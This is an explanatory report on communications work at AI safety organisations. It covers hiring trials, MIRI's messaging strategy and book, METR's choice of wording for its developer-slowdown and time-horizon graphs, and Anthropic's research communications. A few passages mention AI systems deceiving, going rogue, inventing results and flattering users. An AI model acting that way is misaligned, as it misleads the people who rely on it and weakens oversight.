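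Both guides recommend building a portfolio, which can start with a blog or student publication. 80,000 Hours considers it a good sign if someone can write for a few hours a day and finish things. It also warns that sensational or dishonest communication can put people off good ideas, and that people who publish without much input from others can do harm by accident. Probably Good adds that choosing the right employer is especially important in communications, because communications staff amplify someone else's work, whether that work is good or bad.

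### Applications, tests and trials

A portfolio may be enough to get an interview, but many employers also want to see how applicants work. FAR.AI's older process was the most demanding. Applicants spent eight paid hours writing a short blog post about a technical AI safety paper, had a brief non-technical interview, and then did a 40-hour paid trial. For the senior manager job, FAR.AI used a screening call, an interview, a task test, a work trial and reference checks.

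GovAI asks for a written application, then a paid remote test, then an interview and references. MIRI pays promising applicants $150 to complete a trial task and interviews those who do well. METR pays for take-home tests and often an in-person trial of about two days, though this describes its hiring in general, not just for communications.

Tests like these give a career changer a fair chance against someone with a better résumé. A summary of a real paper also shows whether the applicant overclaims, which is hard to judge from polished clips that an editor may have fixed. But a 40-hour trial takes a full working week, which someone with a job or small children may not be able to spare even for pay. FAR.AI offered to look for alternatives.

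AISI has a more formal process. For the 2025 job, applicants submitted a CV and a statement of up to 500 words, then had an interview, a writing task and a second interview. For its 2026 job, which involves briefing ministers and officials, AISI planned a 20-minute screening call, a take-home written exercise, a 50-minute interview and a final 30-minute interview with a senior civil servant. Both jobs require security vetting.

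The developers reveal less about their tests. Google DeepMind asks its writers for a cover letter and a portfolio. Anthropic asks all applicants why they want to work there and suggests an answer of 200 to 400 words. Epoch AI, by contrast, asks applicants for its writing and communications jobs not to send a cover letter.

Employers also set rules on how much AI help applicants may use. In May 2025, Anthropic still asked applicants to confirm that they had not used AI, but it changed the policy that July (Fortune, 2025). Applicants now write their own first drafts and may then use Claude to polish them. They may also use Claude to practice for interviews, but not during take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic gives permission. AISI allows AI help with applications if every example is true and comes from the applicant's own experience. It may reject people who present AI-generated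 ideas as their own.

These rules are hard to enforce in a take-home test, and current models can write a fluent summary of a paper in seconds. A live exercise would reveal more. An employer could give the applicant a paper and a summary of it that contains one subtle exaggeration, then ask what is wrong with the summary.

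## MIRI: building a communications team inside a research institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did technical research for about two decades before it turned to public communication. Until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025), its main aim was to find a way to build AI smarter than people without a catastrophe. This is a branch of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's leaders then became increasingly doubtful that anyone would solve the problem in time. According to Harlan Stewart in the institute's April 2024 newsletter, they also became somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Early in 2024, MIRI announced that communication and policy would come ahead of research.

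In May 2024, communications manager Gretta Duleba stated the objective of MIRI's communications strategy, which was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Most of the jobs described so far begin when researchers hand over a paper, but Duleba's staff had no new finding to publicize. They had to explain a conclusion, and the long argument for it, to policymakers, their advisers and the general public, mostly at an introductory level.

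### From two people to thirteen

At the start of 2024 the team consisted of Duleba, who had joined full time the previous September, and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the work alone since 2014. MIRI hired three more people in the first quarter. Stewart, a former math and programming instructor, started in February as a generalist. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, and Mitchell Howe, who had taught high school English for 19 years, started as writers in late April. *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, by Howe, describes the last change of the year, in which Duleba stopped managing the team to work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

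Three hires were too few for the work, and Duleba called staffing the main thing holding the team back. She wanted people who wrote extremely well, kept to valid arguments and shared MIRI's view of AI. Many candidates had one or two of these qualities, but very few had all three, which she required for the first few jobs. She hoped to stop requiring agreement with MIRI's view once the team was bigger. She thought it was easier to explain the dangers of AI to a good writer than to explain good writing to someone who already believed in the dangers.

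The team was still small in December 2025, with roughly seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. That month MIRI advertised for between two and eight more people. It expected to pay most of them $80,000 to $160,000, and a "stellar" candidate much more. The number of hires depended partly on a fundraiser, which fell well short of its $6 million target. MIRI nevertheless seems to have hired at the top of its range, because by March 2026 the team had grown from five people to 13, according to MIRI (2026). (The five presumably leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares.)

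The jobs have also become more specialized. Stewart is now head of outreach, Rogero is a writer and editor, and Howe is lead media analyst, tracking what the public understands about AI and how well MIRI's messages work. Donald Gauvreau, a former freelance editor who also evaluated AI output for a Google project, is the core communications manager. Stefan Mitikj, who worked in political research and journalism, and Tobias Martin, who worked in education technology, have joined as generalists.

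Duleba's plan to hire good writers first and explain the subject to them afterward may be under way. All three 2024 hires had earlier ties to the field. Stewart had helped survey thousands of researchers about the future of AI, Rogero had taught an AI safety course, and Howe had supported MIRI since its earliest days. The short biographies of Gauvreau, Mitikj and Martin include no such ties, though biographies this short could omit them.

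### Rock and wave

Duleba divided the team's output into "rock" and "wave." Rock is material that should stay useful for several years, such as the website, blog articles and books. Wave is the quick response to the news, mostly interviews, op-eds and social media posts.

She expected each to bring readers to the other. Someone might hear a MIRI researcher on a talk show, look up the institute, read its website or a book, and become worried. They might then subscribe to the newsletter or follow MIRI on social media, where new posts would remind them of the subject. A weak point at any step wastes the work done on the others. An interview accomplishes little, for example, if the viewer then finds an out-of-date website, which was roughly the situation in early 2024.

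Duleba found weak points almost everywhere in MIRI's communications. She decided to start with three slow projects: a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. So for most of 2024, the team appeared to outsiders to be doing little.

Some wave work continued. Stewart revived the newsletter, which had stopped in July 2022, and ran the press office with Duleba. He was also the most active of the new staff on X. He wrote an internal digest of AI news about twice a week and later shared it with other organizations.

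The largest wave project is AI StopWatch, a small newsroom that part of the team opened in May 2026. It publishes two to five posts every day and turns them into an evening email and a podcast of 10 to 20 minutes. In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe explained that existing news services were too full of jargon, too irregular or too careless about sources to recommend to a parent or a member of Congress.

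Howe also wanted to give readers one consistent account of AI, because news stories rest on assumptions that contradict each other. To track these assumptions, Howe and colleagues put about 3,400 articles, videos and other items into a database over six months. Anthropic's model Claude listed up to four unstated assumptions behind each item, then sorted each week's assumptions into groups. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, the number of items that treated AI as a threat to human existence rose modestly, but items that called such fears dangerous or a marketing trick soon outnumbered them. Howe calls the method crude. It relies on one model's reading of each item, and it measures what the media publish, which may differ from what audiences believe.

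### What slowed the work

The website missed its 2024 launch date and opened quietly the following year, with a plain-language explainer and a short briefing. Problems with web developers and changes of strategy partway through caused some of the delay. Howe wrote that the biggest difficulty was the text, which had to explain upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to people who knew much less about the subject than MIRI's usual readers. The writers made many false starts trying to make it both approachable and precise.

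The team's own rules made this harder. Howe listed them in *Communications in Hard Mode*, written six months into the job. Staff don't use euphemisms or repeat claims they have only heard. They don't use arguments they know are weak, even for a true conclusion, and they don't ask for more than they want in order to bargain down. They also avoid lines meant to win applause. A writer can follow all these rules and still produce a page too dull to finish. Howe pushed for livelier writing but found that it was risky too, because readers who enjoy a piece may suspect they are being sold something and discount it.

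To take an invented example, "AI will turn on us" is easy to remember, but it suggests the AI was once loyal, which MIRI doesn't argue. "Systems optimized for imperfectly specified objectives will compete for resources by default" is closer to MIRI's argument, but most people wouldn't finish reading it. The editor has to find a sentence that colleagues agree is both clear and right.

MIRI's senior researchers and new writers often disagreed about how to explain the argument. The researchers had spent years arguing with clever, technically minded people and knew many of the ways such people misread it. The writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary students. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. A staff retreat in August settled part of the disagreement.

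MIRI also had too few people who could speak for it. In 2023 journalists wanted more interviews than it could supply, especially with Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited. Duleba hoped to find another public face, but the role was demanding and hard to fill. Soares and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, have since taken on much of this work, and in 2026 both appeared on national television. Both are among MIRI's most senior people, so interviews still take time from running the institute. In late 2025 MIRI was still looking for more spokespeople.

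In 2024, Duleba said failure would mean that the team had published nothing, still depended on a few people and was still turning away good press requests. MIRI has clearly avoided the first but has made less progress on the other two.

### Testing the message

The team tried two ways of getting evidence on some of its disagreements about audiences. Rogero experimented with rapid message-testing services, which typically show different wordings to different groups of strangers and compare their answers. Duleba wrote out the structure of MIRI's argument and people's usual responses to it, then had long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI to see whether she was right.

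Howe reported "some success" with the conversations but gave no sample sizes or winning phrases, and said the work had mainly produced new hypotheses to test. That makes it closer to a pilot study than to a finding about what persuades people. A quick test can show that one metaphor does better than another without showing why, while a long conversation can reveal the exact step at which someone gets lost, but only for that person.

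The team planned more testing for 2026. Its hiring notice described a hypothetical meeting at which someone reports that MIRI and Palisade Research have tried half a dozen metaphors for one common confusion and found the one that "seems to click with people best." Such tests measure the audience's reaction, and the winning metaphor may still be slightly false, so someone who understands the research has to check it separately.

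MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, cited another kind of test, a survey of people's views on extinction risk before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. MIRI took the results as a sign that the talk had an effect. Such a survey can show that a talk changed attendees' views, but people who go to a talk about a book are probably more open to its argument than most, and answers collected right afterward don't show whether the change lasts.

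### Bluntness as a policy

Several people advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and pragmatic, and to stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that people currently consider reasonable. They said MIRI should preserve its credibility by not seeming weird. Duleba thought they meant well, but she rejected the advice for three reasons.

Her first reason was that many other organizations were already being diplomatic. She said many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public, which left room for one group to speak plainly. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but the argument partly works without that claim. One blunt organization among many cautious ones adds something new, as long as it doesn't cause officials to dismiss the others too.

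She also believed that audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them. This may be true, but her colleagues disagreed about what audiences think.

She thought the most important reason was probably that MIRI was asking for something enormous, and only "the full unvarnished message" would move anyone to do it. This argument is persuasive if only a worldwide halt would be enough. Someone who thinks ordinary regulation would reduce the danger has much less reason to accept it, because such regulation usually gets passed through diplomacy.

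Duleba accepted that some people would ignore MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while, and that a team new to this work was probably making mistakes. Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten review of MIRI's later book that both camps sincerely hold their positions and that each also happens to think its own style is better public relations.

Bluntness does attract attention. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote a very candid op-ed for TIME that was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing, according to Stewart. There was no milder version to compare it with, so it is hard to know whether one would have reached fewer people or persuaded more of them.

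StopWatch partly tests how far the policy extends. MIRI hopes that the site's coverage of jobs, robots and privacy will make readers who don't worry about extinction more willing to consider MIRI's views on it. This is less direct than the 2024 strategy, but the site's tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction," doesn't hide the purpose.

### Staff who already agree

When a team hires only people who believe the same argument, they are unlikely to notice a mistake that they all make. Howe's recap suggests that this is a real concern at MIRI, where the staff argued all year about audiences and tactics but were "on the same page" about the nature of the AI problem and the need for a halt.

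MIRI's answer is partly to require that writers keep to valid arguments. An editor should reject a draft if one of its steps doesn't follow, even if the editor agrees with the conclusion. This probably prevents a lot of sloppy persuasion. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and a writer may not know enough about AI systems to spot one.

The other part is to keep talking to experts. Duleba wrote that discussions with very technical audiences were important for "putting ourselves on trial," because only they could hold MIRI to a high enough standard. She also wrote that MIRI didn't expect to convince a supermajority of recognized AI experts and didn't think it had to. So experts can correct particular errors, but MIRI could stay on course even if most of them rejected its conclusion.

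A passage in Howe's post shows what this can do to the writing. After stating that water flows downhill and that enough enriched uranium will go critical, Howe adds, "Powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with our survival." The sentence is admirably clear, but AI researchers are divided about this claim, whereas scientists agree about the other two. Under MIRI's rules, staff should express their uncertainty, but Howe may have felt none. A reader who didn't know about the dispute would think the matter was settled.

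The comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* give some idea of how the staff handle criticism. One critic accused Yudkowsky and others at MIRI of responding angrily to disagreement, and argued that this would do more harm now that communication was their main work. The critic later withdrew some personal recollections as unreliable. Sabien replied at length, and another reader praised the explanation. But Sabien said that an employee in that position couldn't speak with authority for Yudkowsky or Soares. Someone in communications can explain the argument and pass on an objection, but probably can't concede a point on their behalf.

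A second critic noticed that Sabien was arguing that superintelligent AI would be very hard to make safe, whereas MIRI's position is that building it would almost certainly kill everyone. Sabien saw no conflict between the two, but the second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first doesn't establish it.

Outsiders could check MIRI more easily if it made predictions about the next few years. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* compared this to climate science, where anyone with a forecast for 2100 should also have something to say about 2040 and 2070. Sabien instead compared it to chess, where nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. Sabien added that current models already show some of the deception and other faults that MIRI had warned about. If the chess comparison is right, critics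 will have few chances to prove MIRI wrong before the outcome is known.

### The book and its supplement

The short book in Duleba's plan appeared on September 16, 2025, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. It is about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience, as Soares explained in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. The communications staff spent 2025 preparing and promoting the launch, and neglected some of their other work. They also helped the two authors prepare the online supplement, the detailed reference Duleba had planned. MIRI's governance researchers worked with the authors on a draft treaty for the book's website. On publication day, MIRI offered discussion questions to reading groups and said it might be able to supply free copies.

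Splitting the material in two was a sensible answer to the problem that had held up the website, because the book could be approachable while the online supplement dealt with the objections in full. But most people who buy a book never read its website. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they hadn't fully explained. Collier also argued that modern AI systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values, which might weaken MIRI's case. Sabien replied that the book covered this point and that three chapters of the supplement covered it exhaustively. If a professional reviewer missed the answer or found it inadequate, many ordinary readers probably did too.

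The book reached numbers eight and seven on the New York Times bestseller list. MIRI has publicized these rankings but not the number of copies sold. It told supporters that the book might not have made the list without their help, so the rankings reflect an organized campaign as well as public interest. The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible named the book one of the best of 2025, and its endorsers ranged from Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon. MIRI said journalists' reactions were often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, but MIRI had never expected it to make money.

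The book has also led to a lot of wave content. The authors' interviews drew millions of views, a clip from the Harvard talk went viral on TikTok, and two video channels made films based on the book. By June 2026, the book was available in at least seven other languages.

MIRI has become more confident about the book's impact. In December 2025 it thought it was too early to judge, though it reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Sabien, speaking personally, said it felt like "a slam dunk." By March 2026 MIRI was calling the book an "incredibly valuable resource for alerting policymakers and the general public" and reported that it was still making an impression on the US media.

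These judgments come from people who made the book or worked alongside its authors, and other events make the book's effect hard to isolate. When MIRI announced in late 2026 that a global conversation about AI had begun, it cited a resignation at Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and over a thousand employees, and several incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Many people who started worrying about AI that year had probably never heard of the book.

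The book's effect on legislation is easier to follow, and so far it is modest. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and mentioned it when announcing a bill to keep AI controllable. MIRI called the bill a positive sign but said international coordination was still necessary. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Yudkowsky and Soares had helped brief, said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate.

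## METR: choosing the title of a graph

MIRI's writers start with a conclusion and look for words that will persuade people of it. In July 2025, the research nonprofit METR instead started with an experimental result, that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and had to decide how to present it. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing fast and worried that humanity wasn't ready for it, and they feared people would take the result as proof that AI tools are useless. Organizations seldom explain such decisions in public, but in August METR published an account of how it had chosen the title of the study's main graph.

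### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had an average of five years' experience on their projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with two of Anthropic's Claude models, but they could also choose not to use AI.

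The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, and an organization that wanted the most dramatic number would have been tempted to use that. But the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for that.

The programmers were wrong about the effect even after experiencing it. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. The outside experts METR asked did worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning experts predicting 38%.

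Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their own code and the size of the projects. They warned that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Two titles

METR expected that people would share the graph widely and that many would look at nothing else. It first considered reusing the paper's title, but viewers would have learned nothing about the result from it and would have come up with their own interpretation. That left two main options, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers."

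There was a good case for the first title. The low end of the confidence interval was a 2% slowdown, so the true effect could have been tiny. But even that is far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had made, so the evidence that they overestimated AI was much stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold elsewhere, and suspected that the slowdown might not apply to future models. The title would have suited METR's views too, since readers would not have taken it to mean that AI was useless.

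METR chose the second because it was confident that it had measured a real slowdown among these developers, and it felt that "overestimate" understated that result. Readers particularly needed to hear about the slowdown because it was in some tension with METR's earlier research, which showed AI completing longer and longer tasks. METR also admitted that its general view of AI could be wrong. If its researchers were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have passed their mistake on to everyone else.

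METR credited its independence as a nonprofit for the freedom to publish such a result. (It had less freedom when it later investigated an incident at OpenAI under terms agreed with the company.)

The staff then added as much context as they could to the phrase "AI Slows Down Developers." The finished title began with a phrase about how the result went against experts' forecasts and the developers' own reports, and continued, "Early-2025 AI Slows Down Experienced Open-Source Developers." The title and subtitle also covered the size and complexity of the projects and the number of developers and tasks.

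METR's general rule is to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. Like most organizations, it would rather write the short versions itself than leave them to people who know less about the study. For this trial, the rule might produce the following:

- **Five words:** "AI slowed 16 experienced programmers"
- **One sentence:** "In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to do tasks on familiar projects when they could use AI."
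- **Three sentences:** "In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to do tasks on familiar projects when they could use AI, though the true figure could be as low as 2%. They thought AI had made them faster. The result may not apply to newer tools, or to people working on code they don't know."

A writer has to decide again at each length which facts a reader most needs, and so can't make the short version by cutting off the end of the long one.

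### Preventing a misreading or promoting an opinion

METR aims for something between two extremes it described. An organization that publishes only the conclusions it believes are right passes any mistakes on to its readers, while hurried readers of one that publishes only the data may draw conclusions that the data don't support. With METR's approach, it can be hard to tell whether a writer is preventing a misreading or promoting an opinion.

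The added words "experienced," "early 2025" and "16 programmers" are facts about the trial. Someone who thinks AI is overrated and someone who expects it to transform the economy can both accept them and decide for themselves how far the result extends. "Newer tools probably help" would be a forecast based on METR's general view of AI. That is fine in the discussion section of a paper, where readers can see that it is METR's judgment, but in the title of a graph it would look like a finding.

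The title that METR rejected, "Developers Overestimate Speedup", is a harder case because it is true. But most people who read it would assume that the developers did speed up, just by less than they thought. They would mistake a slowdown for a speedup, and that mistake would suit METR. That seems a sufficient reason to reject the title.

METR's choice of context is more debatable. Most of what it added gives readers reasons to discount the slowdown. The trial had only 16 developers, who were unusually experienced and worked on unusually large projects. Other facts about the trial make the slowdown harder to dismiss. The developers could skip AI whenever they expected it not to help, and those who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the others. A title has room for only a few facts, and METR chose the ones it thought would prevent the most likely mistake. Still, an AI skeptic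 could fairly complain that the caveats were one-sided.

An editor might also object to the present tense, because "Slows Down Experienced Open-Source Developers" sounds like a claim about all such developers. Elsewhere in its account, METR writes "AI slowed down these developers," which covers only what the trial measured.

METR chose the slowdown, but its finished title also covered the overestimate. The headline on the technology site The Register covered both findings too. A page on Bucknell University's website reprinted it as *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*. The caption under the paper's main chart also gives both findings, with the overestimate first.

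METR also says it puts accuracy ahead of influence and tries not to chase clicks at the expense of understanding. This case was a weak test of those principles because the slowdown, though inconvenient for METR's views, was also the more newsworthy of the two findings.

### How the 19% spread

Coverage soon left out much of the context. The Register's headline omitted the developers' experience and the date of the tools. The Bucknell page's author wanted the study to reach the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and any other company hoping to replace staff with AI. eWeek's *Surprise* was headlined "Developers Using AI Take 19% Longer on Tasks," which sounds like a fact about all developers. The article itself was more careful, describing the 16 participants and quoting the authors' statement that AI slowed developers down "in this setting."

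*Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) reports that by April 2026, people on social media and in comment sections usually summarized the finding as AI slowing experienced developers down. They kept the word "experienced", perhaps partly because of METR's title, but left out the kind of project and the age of the tools.

Some versions also changed the number's meaning. *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), translates as "Writing code with AI cuts developers' efficiency by 19%." But if each task takes 19% longer, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks in the same time. The difference is small here, but it grows with the size of the effect. If each task took 100% longer, output would fall by 50%.

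Even the label "open-source developer" misled some people. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* is by a developer who worked on the code behind the discussion site LessWrong, which is technically open source. It says the term wrongly suggested a top programmer contributing to a widely used software library.

None of this proves that METR chose the wrong title. Coverage might have been worse without the added context, and nobody tested different titles against each other the way researchers have tested health press releases.

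### An update with a quieter title

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were unreliable.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
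| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, so the true time saving was probably larger than the estimates.

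METR thought it had caused part of the problem by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

METR believed that AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. Its one-line summary was that the AI tools of late 2025 had probably made open-source developers faster, but that "selection effects" (the missing people and tasks) hid the true size of the gain. The original line follows METR's own rule well because it gives the date of the tools, METR's level of confidence, and the reason for doubt in only 13 words.

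The title of the post was less helpful. It was about experiment design, so someone scrolling past would not guess that the famous 19% was out of date. METR could have written "We no longer have a reliable estimate of how AI affects developers' speed," though "AI now speeds up developers" would have been overclaiming. The text also confusingly gives the result for the returning developers as "a speedup of -18%," which taken literally is a slowdown.

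According to *What AI code costs you after it is written* (Vonk, 2026), the update got much less attention than the original. Vonk found in October that the 19% figure had "travelled everywhere" and that people who quoted it rarely mentioned the February results.

So METR's suspicion about future models was probably right, but that doesn't mean it belonged in the title, because METR had no data on later tools in July 2025.

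METR has since tried one of the new designs it proposed in February, in which everyone works on the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This result would be easy to misquote because it compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI. METR published the pilot as a "note," which it labels as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

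### The earlier graph

METR was cautious about the trial partly because of a bad experience with an earlier graph. In March 2025 it published a chart of the "time horizon" of AI models. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years.

METR meant this to apply only to software tasks that a computer can score automatically, but many people thought it applied to every kind of work. Although the paper discussed this limit at length, METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post, which far more people were likely to read. Those reactions were one reason METR put so much context in the title of the developer graph.

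METR was less careful with the result that fitted its views than with the one that didn't. This could look like a double standard, but the order of events suggests that METR learned from the first graph. It was also cautious about the February 2026 results, even though they were closer to what its researchers expected.

The misreadings continued anyway. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) called the chart a Rorschach test. Optimists cited it as evidence that human-level AI was close, and people worried about AI safety as evidence of coming disaster. Chief executives changed their strategies in case AI could replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these things. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Thompson repeated her remark in an essay on myths about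 the chart.

When the latest version of the chart caused a stir online in May 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. METR also publishes a version for 80% success, which has a similar shape but much shorter times.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's response

Marcus mostly criticized how people read the graph. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin attacked both the research behind the graph and METR's wording.

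Witkin's most serious objections concern the human times, which METR uses to measure how long a task is. Most of the tasks came from a set for which METR had recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calculated that each task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid these engineers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although the fastest could win a bonus. The engineers also lacked background knowledge. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Overestimating the human times would make the time horizons too long as well.

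Witkin also noted that about a third of the tasks in the larger set had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. On the messier half of METR's tasks, which were closer to real work, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argued that this should have been the main result.

Witkin quoted the summary at the top of METR's blog post, where METR proposed measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete." The word "software" appears only in a later sentence about the future, and the summary doesn't mention the 50% success rate. Witkin noted that METR had updated the post as recently as December 2025, four months after it expressed regret about the post's caveats. "The length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time" would have fixed both problems with a few extra words.

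METR gave Transformer no comment before publication. The closest thing to a reply is METR (2026), a January note in which one of the graph's main authors listed the graph's limits. METR (2026) says that people overstate how precise the measurements are. For instance, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. The note also concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but does not discuss the hourly pay.

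The author still defended the trend, arguing that the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000, so even sizable errors in the human times would barely change how quickly time horizons double. Witkin had anticipated this argument and replied that the errors might differ between short and long tasks. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task but a great deal on a ten-hour one, in which case progress would be slower than the graph suggests. The METR author acknowledged a related weakness, that the times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured.

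*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, has since tested part of this dispute by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people could more than double or halve a model's time horizon. This supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual numbers. It doesn't settle the argument, because ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

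Even a reliable trend may be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

METR has also corrected a mistake of its own, disclosing in March 2026 that its statistical model had not been fitting the time horizons as it had described (METR 2026).

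In November METR released a new version of the graph with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, first limits the subject to capabilities relevant to AI R&D, then warns that these "are getting harder to measure."

This time at least one headline included the main limit. The headline of Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, adds that the gains "lag on judgment." According to the article, models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The article also says the original graph showed time horizons doubling every four months, although the main figure in METR's summary was about seven months.

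## Anthropic: explaining research that also shapes the company's reputation

Unlike METR, Anthropic sells access to its AI models, and much of its safety research is about what its own model, Claude, does wrong. When its writers explain a fault in Claude, they are also describing the company's main product. The explanation may put customers off, or it may persuade them that Anthropic is more honest than its competitors.

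### Who writes and who reviews

Anthropic has an editorial team separate from its research communications staff. The company says the team's work ranges "from digital and printed publications to public events." The division isn't strict, since the research communications lead, Stuart Ritchie, also has writers on his team. Ritchie shared a post on Bluesky advertising for one to cover economics.

Anthropic says the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, exists partly to "tell the world what we're learning" about the problems that powerful AI may cause. The institute brings together three of the company's research teams, so their members now work in a unit that has public communication as one of its goals.

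Anthropic often publishes the same research in more than one version. Its alignment researchers publish long technical posts on their own site, the Alignment Science Blog, and the company's main site carries shorter versions. Anthropic also publishes explainers for readers with no background in the field. *Unlocking AI understanding* describes "dictionary learning," a method for finding out how a model represents concepts such as "screwdrivers" or "Paris." It claims that researchers can now work out what models are "thinking," but only "to some limited degree," a qualifier that a less careful editor might have cut. It also uses a problem for the whole field to introduce the company's solution, opening with the claim that nobody understands how language models work and then crediting Anthropic's team with pioneering the method.

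In March 2026 Anthropic launched a blog about AI in science. In *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026), it promised features on particular results, practical guides for researchers and news roundups, some by guest writers. In one of the first pieces, Matthew Schwartz described supervising Claude through a theoretical physics calculation. Anthropic admitted in the announcement that AI models can invent results, flatter their users and get stuck on problems an expert would find trivial. But the blog is about what AI can do for scientists, and Anthropic sells AI to scientists. A later guest, the physicist Matt von Hippel, had challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field, and his post is called "Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops." Anthropic would presumably have been less likely to feature him if Claude had failed.

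Researchers also explain their work in person. Anthropic films some of these conversations for its YouTube channel, choosing the questions and editing the answers. It has much less control over interviews with reporters.

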